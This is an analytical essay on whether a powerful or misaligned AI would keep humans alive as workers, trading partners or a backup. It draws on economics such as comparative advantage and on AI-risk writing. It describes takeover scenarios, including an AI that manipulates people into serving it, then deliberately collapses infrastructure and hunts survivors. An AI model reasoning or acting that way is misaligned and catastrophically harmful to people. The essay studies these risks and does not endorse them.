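# Would advanced AI keep humans around as useful servants?

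## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what would happen to people if AI systems became powerful enough to decide it. Some expect that such systems would keep people alive because people are useful, an idea the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that people already spend their working lives building server farms, power stations and chip factories for AI, and digging up rare earths, a job too messy for robots. He sees no reason for a superintelligence to get rid of such servants, who are "pretty cheap too". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their 2025 book. They think people would survive only if they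 stayed useful to the AI or it cared about them in particular, and they expect neither.

Suppose that one or more AI systems could decide what becomes of humanity. Would the usefulness of human work give them a reason to keep people alive, and if so, how many and for how long? The number and duration matter because nearly everyone could die even if an AI kept some humans as useful servants. For example, it might keep only ten thousand technicians and replace them after five years.

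The question supposes an AI powerful enough to determine whether people live or die, which goes a step beyond what researchers usually mean by losing control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system could meet that definition without being that powerful. The likelihood of either situation is a separate subject.

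### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the work a human can do. In a small hospital, an AGI could keep the accounts, read the scans, train the nurses and, given a suitable robot body, mop the floors. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call the term nebulous and define it more narrowly, by the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they break down into ten abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure only mental abilities. The broader meaning suits this question better, because an AI that reasons like an engineer but cannot replace a broken pump still needs a person to do it.

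Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion; a superintelligence would have a similar lead over people in engineering, persuasion and military planning.

Misaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. For example, a cleaning robot whose makers wanted a clean house might learn in training to leave no dirt where its camera can see it, and so sweep the dust under the rug. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment by conduct, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines a misaligned superintelligence as one that gives human welfare zero weight. That suits an economic model, but it adds indifference to human welfare to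 the definition, and an AI could have goals that nobody intended and still care somewhat about people.

The second idea is indifference, which means giving people no weight in a decision, for or against. A motorist has nothing against the insects that hit the windscreen, but does not slow down for them.

Two more terms describe why an agent values something. A thing has instrumental value if the agent values it as a means to something else, and terminal value if the agent values it for its own sake. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket pockets their car keys, then takes them out again when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. The person still wants chocolate, so they order a chocolate pizza.

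Yudkowsky also gives the distinction a mathematical form. An agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a set of beliefs about how probable each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action is

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Suppose a man's sister has pneumonia. He assigns utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Giving her penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9, and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin is not in his utility function, so its value comes entirely from its effect on her chance of survival. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would try to keep it away from her, though he would love her as much as before.

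People whom an AI valued only as workers would be like the penicillin. They could lose all their value to the AI if the facts changed, for example if a better machine arrived, even if what the AI ultimately wanted stayed the same. One creature can have both sorts of value. A farmer may be fond of a sheepdog that also does useful work, and the fondness becomes clear only when the dog is too old to work.

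### Five fates

Arguments about usefulness often run together several outcomes that have little in common.

| Fate | Why the creature survives | Familiar case | Does survival depend on usefulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | Its work, under someone else's direction, is worth having | A plough ox | Yes |
| Trading partner | It has something to offer and can refuse a bad bargain | Two countries exchanging cloth and wine | Yes, and on the power to refuse |
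| Livestock | Its body, its young or some by-product of its life is worth having, and the keeper sets the numbers | Dairy cows, honeybees | Yes, but not on work that anyone directs |
| Pet | The keeper values it for its own sake | A cat that catches no mice | No |
| Creature left alone | Nobody gains enough by removing it | Fish in a deep ocean trench | No |

"Servant" covers both slaves and employees. Unlike trading partners, neither has the option of walking away. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with the economist David Ricardo's classic example, in which England and Portugal both gain by specialising and exchanging cloth for wine. Each country could supply itself instead, so neither will accept terms that leave it worse off. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, the dictator would still want to divide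 the work efficiently between the two, but whether the Portuguese gained anything would depend on the dictator's preferences, and their alternative to accepting the dictator's terms might be death.

Livestock can live well. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares people to bees, which provide humans with pollination, a benefit that is not trivial to replace. Humans therefore have a reason to look after bees, and an AGI might find people worth nurturing in the same way. Bees belong with cows in the table because nobody gives them instructions. The comparison is reassuring only if what people provide is also not trivial to replace, since a beekeeper with a cheap mechanical pollinator would need some other reason to keep hives.

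Some arrangements fit more than one category in the table. In one of Thompson's models, a dominant AI taxes people, taking part of what they produce and leaving them enough to keep producing. These people direct their own work, like a trading partner, but have no say in the terms, and the AI treats their output much as a farmer treats wool.

Being left alone is a third possibility, outside the choice that Yudkowsky and Soares offer between being useful and being cared for. They rule it out, arguing that an AI could get more use out of the matter and energy in human bodies by rearranging them. Stock thinks an AI would hardly want the Earth, because machines do best in a cold vacuum and space has no practical limit. Even if Stock is right, an AI that does not want human property could still do great harm through side effects such as pollution. Thompson also considers this case, and suggests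 that people might bribe the AI to stop, if the two sides could define and enforce the terms without too much effort. It is hard to see what people could offer, because the AI in this case is self-sufficient and needs nothing from them.

### A test for keeping people for their work

Whatever an AI's final goal, waste leaves less for it. Thompson therefore expects even a misaligned superintelligence to economise, choosing the least costly means to whatever it wants. On that assumption, a simple piece of bookkeeping puts the various arguments on one footing. It is only bookkeeping, and none of the authors named here proposed it in this form. An AI has reason to keep a person for that person's work only if

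V − U − D > B

V is what the person's work is worth to the AI in a year. U is upkeep, which covers the food, energy, land and general supervision needed to keep the person alive and working. D is the resources needed to direct the person, including for explaining the task and checking the result. B is the net gain the same resources would bring in their best alternative use, where the alternatives include machines that do the same job. Economists call B the opportunity cost.

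Suppose an AI needs someone to repair pumps, and we measure everything in units of whatever the AI wants. A human mechanic does work worth 100 a year. Upkeep takes 40 and directing the work takes 20, which leaves a gain of 40. The best other use for those 60 units is solar panels, which would return 75, a gain of 15. The AI therefore gains more by keeping the mechanic.

Now a robot comes along that does the same repairs for 30 a year, including its construction and supervision. The robot's gain is 70, and it frees 30 units for solar panels, which bring in another 7.5, for a total of 77.5. The mechanic does the same work as before, and it still yields a net gain of 40, but the mechanic now fails the comparison because 40 is less than 77.5. Yudkowsky and Soares have this situation in mind in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, where they grant that humans are useful for many things but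 deny that humans are the best solution to most of them.

The robot replaces the mechanic only if the AI can spare one. If there are only ten such robots and each earns far more doing other work, the mechanic keeps the job because of comparative advantage. How long the mechanic keeps it then depends largely on how soon the AI can build more robots.

D is the easiest term to overlook. A reader's comment under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a toddler who offers to make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. Most parents would decline even though the toddler works for free, because the supervision, delay and ruined food would outweigh the help. The commenter thinks that for a superintelligence with well-made robots, using a human for any task at all might have negative value.

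V should include the value of keeping people in reserve. Stock mentions that people could serve as insurance against an unforeseen crisis, and a person in reserve may be worth something even in a year with no crisis. The comparison should likewise include the cost of storing spare robots for the same emergency.

The sum has to be positive for each additional person and in each year. A positive sum for the thousandth mechanic doesn't imply one for the eight-billionth human. The same commenter divides the problem into four questions: whether an AI would do better to hire humans for any task, whether the wage would reach subsistence (the least on which a person can stay alive), whether there would be enough such tasks for the present population, and whether all this would hold in the long run. The commenter thinks the answer to the first is probably yes, doubts that wages would reach subsistence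 except in an early transition, and finds the rest very implausible. Those are one person's hunches, but they illustrate the difference between some human work still being useful and humanity surviving by working.

Humans could fail the test and still survive, as pets and deep-sea fish do. Passing it would not guarantee them wages or freedom, since a plough ox passes and has neither.

### Jobs and survival

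A more familiar question is whether people will still have jobs once machines can do everything. It differs from this one in who owns the machines. While humans own them, the income goes to humans, and a person whose labour has lost its value can live on dividends, public support or family. One reason for optimism in the debate over the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* is that humans will own the AIs and spend the gains on things other humans can produce, but this reason doesn't apply to an AI that answers to nobody.

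Economists' work on jobs is still relevant, because V is close to what they call the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. A human mechanic does not become cheaper than a robot just because the owner changes. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models an economy after AGI in which computing power and robots substitute perfectly for human labour. Output grows faster than before, but labour becomes less valuable and wages fall as the machines accumulate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate the work, and labour's share of the economy approaches zero. An AI deciding whether to keep a mechanic would likewise have no reason to spend more on the person than on a replacement.

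*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* also relaxes Restrepo's assumption that every kind of task takes the same amount of computation to automate. People move about and handle objects easily, but automating these tasks can take enormous amounts of computation. In the model, if the computation required is high enough relative to what is available, humans keep some physical jobs for a long time. Evidence about robots is needed to establish how much computation these jobs actually require.

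In *What about the horses*, Tabarrok reports that some critics in the economists' debate accept that human labour will keep some value, but think it may be worth less than the cost of staying alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise treats having something useful to do as insufficient for human flourishing, and looks for other mechanisms to make up the difference. A human society can cover the shortfall through taxes or charity, but an AI indifferent to humans would have no motive to do so.

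### The four views

Some people think advanced AI could not do without humans. Others, including Thompson, think it might well be able to, but would often gain more by trading with people than by robbing or killing them. A third group disagrees with both and thinks people would not be the best means to any goal an AI is likely to have. Many in this group conclude that human survival would depend on whether the AI cares about people. The three groups disagree mainly about what the history of working animals implies, whether a person's work would cover their upkeep, how long AI would depend on human labor, and whether an AI with a use for people would pay them or force them to work.

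## The view that advanced AI could not do without people

If people supplied something that no machine could provide, the test V − U − D > B would be easy to pass. B would no longer include a robot that does the same job, and V could be as large as everything the AI would lose without people. Even an AI with no affection for anyone would then protect people, as a factory owner in a desert protects the only well. Writers have suggested several things that might be something only people can supply.

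### Helping machines reproduce

The oldest suggestion is that machines would need people in order to reproduce. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, made it in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press signed "Cellarius". He applies the new theory of evolution to machinery and predicts that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expects the machines to "treat us kindly", because they will need people to feed them, repair them, bury their dead and help them breed. Until machines develop reproductive organs, he writes, "they are entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species".

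Butler argues that machines would be at least as badly off without people as people would be without animals. If every other animal in Great Britain died and all contact with other countries stopped, he says, a great many people would die too. The argument is stronger for a data centre than for a steam engine, since a data centre depends on people all over the world who run mines, chip factories and power stations and make repairs. An AI that killed them would soon stop working.

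Butler also gave the best reply, which is that the dependence lasts only until machines can reproduce by themselves. He saw that machines were already helping to make other machines. People had every interest in taking this further, though he thought "a fertile union between two steam engines" was still very remote. He returned to the point in *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. The novel includes a treatise whose fictional author grants that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system", but adds that they have only recently acquired the germs of a mouth and stomach, and might advance just as far in reproduction.

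In *The Machines*, the treatise's final chapter, some of the author's countrymen take comfort in being useful and see no need to worry about human happiness as long as man remains "in any way profitable to the machines". The author rejects this view and calls for the destruction of every mechanical improvement of the past three hundred years. He is horrified by the thought of anything surpassing humanity, however kindly it might behave. But even for someone who doesn't share his horror, the comfort is weak, because it lasts only as long as the machines benefit from people. How long that is depends on how soon robots and factories could maintain and copy machines without human help.

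### A search for other arguments

In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was drafting a survey of responses to AI risk, asked LessWrong readers for more arguments of this kind. The draft had a category called "They Will Need Us", for the claim that AI is no great danger because it will always need something humans have. Sotala was certain of having heard the claim many times but had only two sources for it, Butler's letter and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can equal a human mind. Sotala already had enough sources on the benefits of trading with people, and wanted only arguments that destroying humanity would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable.

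Readers in a forum thread suggested few arguments for this view. One proposed the *Matrix* films, and another mentioned the idea that machines can't be truly creative. A third recalled hearing that an AI would respect its creators, which would give it a reason to care about people but not a need for them. Someone objected that citing a letter from 1863 made the position look like a straw man. Two suggestions did give an AI a practical reason to preserve humanity: that people could rebuild machine civilisation after a disaster, and that their history is evidence about aliens. Better arguments may well exist, since these come from a single thread on a forum where many readers already took the danger seriously.

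The published survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), does not include "They Will Need Us" among its reasons for doing nothing. It lists three: that AGI is too distant to matter, that it poses little risk, and that human extinction would not matter. Sotala and Yampolskiy come closest to the category when they discuss legal and economic controls, where they warn that AGIs might have no reason to keep people around once people had negligible power. They add that anyone who expects AGIs to keep people as trading partners is assuming that the AGIs could not, or would not, eliminate people and create better partners.

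### People as a backup

The idea of people as a backup came from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who popularised the term "technological singularity". A LessWrong reader who had interviewed Vinge for a book reported that he gave two reasons for keeping people. The first was that life is like threaded code, a style of programming in which a program is a long chain of calls to small subroutines. It is hard to remove one subroutine and be sure nothing else depended on it. The second was that if all the machines went away, people would build up to a singularity again, because that is in their nature.

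People could be a good backup for an AI because they fail for different reasons. A flaw in shared software might disable every copy of the AI at once and leave people unharmed. People also need much less industry to reproduce than machines do. An essay on LessWrong, which argues that an AI should keep only a few thousand humans, points out that people on an Earthlike planet need just clean water, shelter and something edible, while even a simple robot takes dozens of chemical elements and a long supply chain. Keeping people could be worthwhile even if the danger were unlikely. If an AI values its future at a trillion units, faces a one-in-a-million chance of total failure each century, and expects people to restore it half the time, keeping them is worth 500,000 units a century.

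The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that people would restore the same AI. They might build one with different goals, which would be no use to the old one, and if they found a stored copy of the AI that had once ruled them, they might well leave it switched off. They could even build a rival while the first AI was still running, which the LessWrong essay gives as a reason not to leave billions of people unsupervised. Dormant copies of the AI, stored on several kinds of hardware deep underground or on other planets, would at least have the original AI's goals when they restarted. People would be worth keeping as well only if they protected against disasters that those copies could not survive.

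People would also have to stay capable of rebuilding. Stock describes a future in which AI has run everything for a century and then stops. The survivors have no seeds, no simple tools, no knowledge of farming and no way to read their digital records. They could not restart a chip industry. An AI that wanted a working backup would have to make sure some people kept practicing these skills, perhaps in communities that farm and smelt metal without its help.

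Of these arguments, the backup argument comes closest to showing that an AI would need large numbers of people, since no one has ever run an advanced industrial economy with a few thousand workers. But a colony of 10,000 people that grew by 1% a year would reach a billion in roughly 1,160 years, so an AI able to wait that long would need only the colony.

### Human history as evidence about aliens

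Another reader who answered Sotala argued that many kinds of superintelligence would preserve human history and run simulations of it. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens, possibly dangerous ones, and would want to know what forms they could take. Humanity would be its best-documented case of a species that evolved intelligence and went on to build machines. The AI wouldn't need to share any human values for this argument to apply, and the reader's example wants only as many gold atoms as possible. The reader didn't claim that the argument covers every superintelligence, or even 99% of those likely to be built. Chakrabarti (2025) similarly writes in *Epistle to the Successor* that humans could be useful data if an AI met other biological intelligences that act in groups.

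Other readers doubted that the AI would need living people for this. One thought that a single generation would provide more than enough data. The proponent expected the study to last for billions of years, because the threat from aliens was serious and humans could reveal a lot about it. The reader replied that even if the subject were inexhaustible, the AI would keep studying it only if that were the best use of additional resources. The alternatives included studying other AIs, designing new forms of life, or raising a few humans for experiments. A different reader noted that the argument doesn't guarantee anyone a long or good life, since an AI that accurately re-enacted human history would also re-enact its famines.

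The same reader expected diminishing returns, and elementary statistics gives an idea of how quickly they set in. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so keeping eight billion people instead of 10,000, which is 800,000 times as many, would make the average only about 900 times as precise. Averages do miss exceptional individuals, and Chakrabarti argues that a few people among billions produce extraordinary ideas while most of the rest sustain the civilisation that makes them possible. But that is an argument for human diversity in general and has little to do with aliens. To study the past, an AI would already have libraries, genomes and a great deal of video, which it could use without having to feed anyone.

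### The servants AI already has

Stock illustrates his claim that people already serve AI with a story. A moderately clever AI decides to make people its minions and, to avoid a revolt, convinces them that it is serving them. They build its hardware, install monitors everywhere and give it control of their weapons. Stock points out that countries already compete to do these things and spend trillions of dollars on them. If an AI got rid of these people, it would lose workers it never had to recruit.

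This is good evidence that AI depends on human work today. It is weaker evidence that AI has servants, because the people who build data centres work for companies that hope to sell something to other people. For the same reason, AI has to do almost nothing to support or direct these workers, since people grow their own food, choose their own tasks and check their own work. That would change if an AI took over the world's farmland and power stations, because it could then use the land and electricity that kept people alive for something else.

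Stock himself describes how the need for people could end. An AI that tired of humanity, he writes, could wait a hundred years while people went on serving it, in part by mass-producing intelligent robots and training them to do everything that humans do. Then, without warning, the AI would turn itself off. Power, water and transport would fail everywhere, and 95% of the population would die within months. The AI would later switch itself back on, find its equipment almost undamaged and hunt down the survivors. The treatise in *Erewhon* describes an early version of this danger, comparing a sudden loss of steam power to doubling the population without any more food.

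Stock doesn't expect any of this to happen. He thinks it would happen only if the AI lacked gratitude and curiosity, and begrudged people even the small amount of resources they need. But gratitude and curiosity would be reasons to care about people, and willingness to spare the resources would be a reason to leave them alone, whereas the AI in his scenario no longer needs anyone's labour by the end of the century.

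AI's need for people could also disappear faster than the earlier stages of automation would suggest. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider AI development that requires both human and machine insight. Halving the human share of the work would at most double the speed of development, but cutting it from 50% to 1% could make development dozens of times faster, because human work is the bottleneck.

### The parable of the bees

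The essay that compares people to bees, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is partly an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one of his parables, some sparrows look for an owl chick to raise as their servant, and the reader can guess that this will end badly for them. The essay proposes another parable, set in 10,000 BC, in which learned bees write papers about the threat from *Homo sapiens*. The bees are right that humans will become immensely powerful and might wipe them out, but they give this danger too much weight, because humans will turn out to have an interest in keeping bees alive.

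Behind the parable is a claim about how often such stories end well. The author thinks that powerful creatures with conflicting goals overwhelmingly tend to settle into one of three peaceful relationships:

- **Mutualism**, in which both sides gain. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves roam near their young. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, and the wolves have learned to leave the young monkeys alone.
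- **Avoidance**, in which each side finds it cheaper to keep away than to fight. A swimmer who sees a jellyfish swims somewhere else.
- **Indifference**, the commonest of the three. People hardly ever think about plankton.

The author thinks catastrophes make up a small, even negligible, share of all the relationships in nature, and does not expect greater intelligence to change the proportions. A technology that could kill whole schools of jellyfish might also let a diver deal with one jellyfish at a time, and then nobody would bother to eradicate them. Similarly, greater capability could make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them. If it wanted a rare orchid, for example, it might search for the plants itself and enlist people to dig them up.

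The low rate of catastrophe depends heavily on which relationships one counts. Most ocean species have never been in the way of anything people wanted to build. The author acknowledges that rainforest species, to which people were equally indifferent, have fared much worse. As an invented example, suppose people share a planet with 100,000 other species, have rebuilt the habitats of 2,000 and have wiped out 1,000 of those. The overall rate of catastrophe is 1%, but among species whose habitat people rebuilt it is 50%. An AI that expanded on Earth would soon need land, water and energy that people use, so the higher rate seems more relevant. If it went into space, as Stock expects, the lower rate might apply. A count of living species also leaves out those that other species have already driven to extinction.

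Greater capability need not make every option cheaper to the same degree, either. Avoiding someone costs something every year, while eliminating them is a single expense. If avoidance costs A a year, elimination costs E, and the AI plans T years ahead, then elimination is cheaper when

E < A × T

With E at 1,000 and A at 1, an agent planning for the next 50 years would choose avoidance, while one planning for a million years would choose elimination unless it expected to gain something from people in the meantime. The author is right that victims fight back, often in ways that make a war of destruction harder to sustain the longer it lasts. That raises E for rival gangs and hostile nations, but it would raise E little for an AI that already had the power to decide whether humanity lived.

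Mutualism in nature also persists partly because the partners can't make substitutes for each other. Wolves, for example, can't build a better monkey. An AI that designs robots might build one that collects orchids better than people do. The author even suggests that the AI could employ people to train robots, as some workers already train their own replacements, but those people would be useful in this way only until the training ended.

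The standard for a peaceful outcome is also low. The author describes people as avoiding mosquitoes, and the relationship as nowhere near catastrophic for mosquitoes as a class, even though people kill enormous numbers of them. By that standard, an AI could kill most of humanity without causing a catastrophe, provided the species survived. The examples from nature do show that powerful creatures rarely set out to exterminate weaker ones, and an AI that wanted only to master Go might well ignore people. But the plankton in those examples did not survive by being useful to anyone who might have harmed them.

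### Letters to a superintelligence

Some writers have put the case to the AI directly. Turchin (2017) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* in the hope that an AI would read it early in its development and see practical reasons to spare humanity. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) drew on a later version of that message in their own letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, which addresses an AI that neither loves nor hates people. They try to persuade it that killing people would be a mistake by its own standards.

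Few of the letter's reasons involve human work. The main one that might is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. The AI could discover a use for people later, and bringing them back might take more resources than keeping them. People could also continue to produce training data, or act as ambassadors to aliens who distrust machines. Many of the other reasons are warnings that someone may be watching. The AI might be in a simulation that humans are running to test it, its makers might have hidden a trap in its code, or another AGI with human values might be in hiding. According to the letter, keeping people would also take only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources. A similar appeal, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, offers human help in finding the AI's blind spots and asks the AI to upgrade human minds.

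One reader answered Miller and colleagues in the voice of an AI that cares only about making squiggles. This AI would probably keep people in some form while it worked out its strategy, since that would take comparatively few resources. But it warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". The option of using people later is valuable because the AI is unsure how useful they will be, and that value shrinks as it learns more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people will prove to be worth 1,000 units, and keeping them takes 5. The expected benefit is 10, so the AI keeps them. Once further research has lowered the chance to 0.1%, the expected benefit is only 1, so the AI no longer keeps them.

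The LessWrong essay in favour of keeping a few thousand people is a point-by-point reply to the same letter. Its author notes that the letter has no figures to support the claim that resurrection would take more resources than preservation. Even if the claim is true, the author argues, preserving humanity doesn't require billions of people, just as conserving three-toed sloths doesn't require a billion sloths. A few thousand people in a space habitat, with the AI controlling their life support, would provide most of the benefits with little risk and few resources. The author also disputes that keeping people in comfort and freedom would take few resources, because their population would keep growing. In much of the rest of the essay, the author condemns human cruelty, which would matter to an indifferent AI only if it made people dangerous.

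The warnings about hidden observers are different, because they could protect everyone, including people who do no useful work. The rejoinder's author dismisses them as religion for machines. The AI can't test them, and one can just as easily imagine a simulation run by AIs to see whether humans enslave their machines. If the possible rewards are equally large, the AI's choice should depend on whether observers who would reward mercy are more likely than observers who would reward the opposite. Miller and colleagues have some reason to think they are, since future humans would be especially curious about the period in which their ancestors built AGI and would look kindly on an AI that had spared people in the simulation. That reasoning requires humans to have survived somewhere to run the simulation.

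One reader objected that a superintelligence would presumably have thought of all these arguments without help. The economist James Miller, the letter's lead author, and his co-authors also encourage people to share copies of it so that it ends up in the training data of future AIs and could influence them before any became powerful. If that worked, it would change what an AI believed or wanted without making people any more useful. Chakrabarti, who rewrote the letter in 2025, admits that the exercise is probably quixotic. Miller still sees practical benefit as the best hope. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), he puts humanity's chance of survival at between 10% and 40%, and thinks it depends mainly on whether even an unaligned superintelligence would see some advantage in preserving people and sharing a small part of the universe with them.

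## The view that AI would gain by trading with people

Even an AI that could do every job itself might do better to buy some things from people. The argument comes from the theory of international trade, which explains why a country gains by importing goods that it could make more efficiently at home. People would be useful to the AI if they freed it for work that it valued more, even if they were replaceable and not good at anything.

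### Cloth and wine

David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) gives an example in which Portugal needs fewer workers than England to make either cloth or wine. The table shows how many workers each country needs for a year to make one unit of each good.

| | One unit of cloth | One unit of wine | Cloth given up to make one unit of wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 workers | 120 workers | 1.2 units |
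| Portugal | 90 workers | 80 workers | 0.89 units |

Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods because it makes each with less labour. Comparative advantage, however, depends on opportunity cost. To make a unit of wine, England takes 120 workers away from cloth, where they would have made 1.2 units. Portugal gives up only 0.89 units of cloth (80/90), so it has the comparative advantage in wine. England has the comparative advantage in cloth, because each country's opportunity cost of cloth is the inverse of its opportunity cost of wine.

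Suppose England has 220 workers and Portugal has 170, just enough for each country to make one unit of cloth and one of wine. If England makes only cloth and Portugal only wine, total output rises from 2 units of cloth to 2.2, and from 2 units of wine to 2.125. They can then swap one unit of cloth for one of wine. This leaves England with 1.2 units of cloth and 1 of wine, and Portugal with 1 of cloth and 1.125 of wine, so both have more than before without any extra work. Any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine would leave both better off.

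When two producers have different opportunity costs, specialising can raise their total output, and trade can leave each at least as well off as it would be alone. Under the theorem, the gain may still be tiny, and one side may still prefer a third option to both trading and producing alone.

The economist Alan Deardorff lists the assumptions of the modern version in *The Ricardian Model* (2007). Labour is the only input, and a unit of output takes the same amount of labour however much a country makes. Markets are competitive and trade has no costs. Each country has a fixed number of workers, who can change industries but can't cross the border. Saylor Academy's *Ricardian Model Assumptions* adds full employment, so the model can't be evidence that trade will keep everyone in work.

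Ricardo recognised that his case for specialisation depended on capital and labour staying in their own countries. If they could move freely, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would do best if Portugal made both goods. All 390 workers, producing at the Portuguese rate, could make 2.29 units of each good, which is more than they could make under specialisation. He thought capital stayed at home because its owners distrusted foreign governments and disliked leaving their own country. An AI that could move land, metal and energy from human uses to its own would not be restrained by such feelings.

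### Smith's argument from limited computing power

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies Ricardo's reasoning to AI. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals. Smith thinks computing power limits AI as time limits the investor, since the number of chips in the world is always finite, and human brains and muscles can work without them.

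In Smith's main example, an amount of computing power he calls a gigaflop can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value by seeing the patient. Smith says only that her time would be worth much less in any other job, so we will assume $50.

| Assignment | AI produces | Human produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
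| AI sees the patient, human does other work | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI does engineering, human does other work | $2,000 | $50 | $2,050 |
| AI does engineering, human sees the patient | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times as good a doctor, but anyone who hired it as a doctor for that reason would get less than half the possible output.

Technologists often tell Smith that he has failed to imagine how cheap computing will become. He replies that comparative advantage would still matter, however abundant computing became. More AI makes society richer, he argues, and a richer society wants more from its AI, which raises the value of AI's best uses. AI therefore stays too valuable to use for its least productive tasks.

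This argument explains who does which job better than it explains pay. In the example, five of the human doctor's appointments are worth one of the AI's, so nobody would pay her more than a fifth of the AI's price. If the computing power for an AI appointment rents for $2,000, she could charge up to $400, so she can charge the full $200. If the rent falls to $50, she can charge at most $10. She may still have the comparative advantage in medicine at that price, even if she can't live on it. Smith himself cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

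A lot therefore depends on whether computing power stays expensive. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* (2026) argues that the easy savings may be nearly over. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, while chip density can increase only about 140-fold more before a transistor's gate is one carbon atom wide. But chips did not become 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere. A limit on how many transistors fit on a chip also doesn't limit how many chips the world can make.

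Smith says his argument holds only if AI faces a limit that people don't. Computing power meets this condition, but energy doesn't, because people need energy too. If it were easy to turn more energy into more computing power, he says, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He gives two milder precedents. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short, and cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. He is optimistic because chips are very hard to make. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which suggests that something other than energy limits production.

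When Smith reissued *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he complained that most readers had taken it as an unconditional promise of jobs, and he moved the condition those jobs depend on to the top. He now names two limits that would satisfy it, a shortage of computing power and legal restrictions on the land and energy that data centres use. He favours some legal restrictions of this kind. A government could impose such restrictions on a company, but not on an AI with the power to decide humanity's fate. Smith assumes throughout that people own the AI, and he lists the possibility that they might stop owning it among his worries.

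### Hamburgers and cat videos

A LessWrong post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, applies the theorem of comparative advantage to a powerful AI trading for itself. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, while a person could make only one. Suppose the person makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

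The AI's gain depends on the price. It saves 15 joules on each video at a price of one hamburger, the least a person would accept, and nothing at four. Deardorff explains that when one trading partner is too small to supply all that the other wants, competition drives the price to the point where the larger partner, which still makes both goods, neither gains nor loses from the trade. If many AIs competed to buy from a comparatively tiny human economy, people would therefore get the whole benefit, and the AIs would have no particular reason to care if the trade stopped. A single AI could bargain for a better price, but it would save at most 15 joules a video.

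Those 15 joules are worth having only if the AI can't use the 10,000 that the person spends. If it can, it could make 500 videos with them. The post concludes that the AI would much rather have the energy, so trade would protect only people who already had some other protection. This is a more extreme form of Smith's condition. Computers can't run on food, but solar panels on the land used to grow it could power them.

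The gain from trade can also disappear without any conflict over resources. If the AI learned to make videos for 5 joules, it would give up one hamburger for each video, the same as a person does, and neither side could gain by specialising. Smith's claim that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something fails when opportunity costs are equal, and when they are nearly equal the advantage is worth very little.

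### Building more AI instead of hiring people

In late 2025 Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, released a web tool that divides work between ten people and ten AIs. In it, total output is highest when the people do some of the work, even if the AIs are far better at everything. Simon Lermen objected in *Comparative advantage and AI* that nothing would keep the number of AIs at ten. Anyone with enough chips could run as many as they liked, and the world keeps adding chips.

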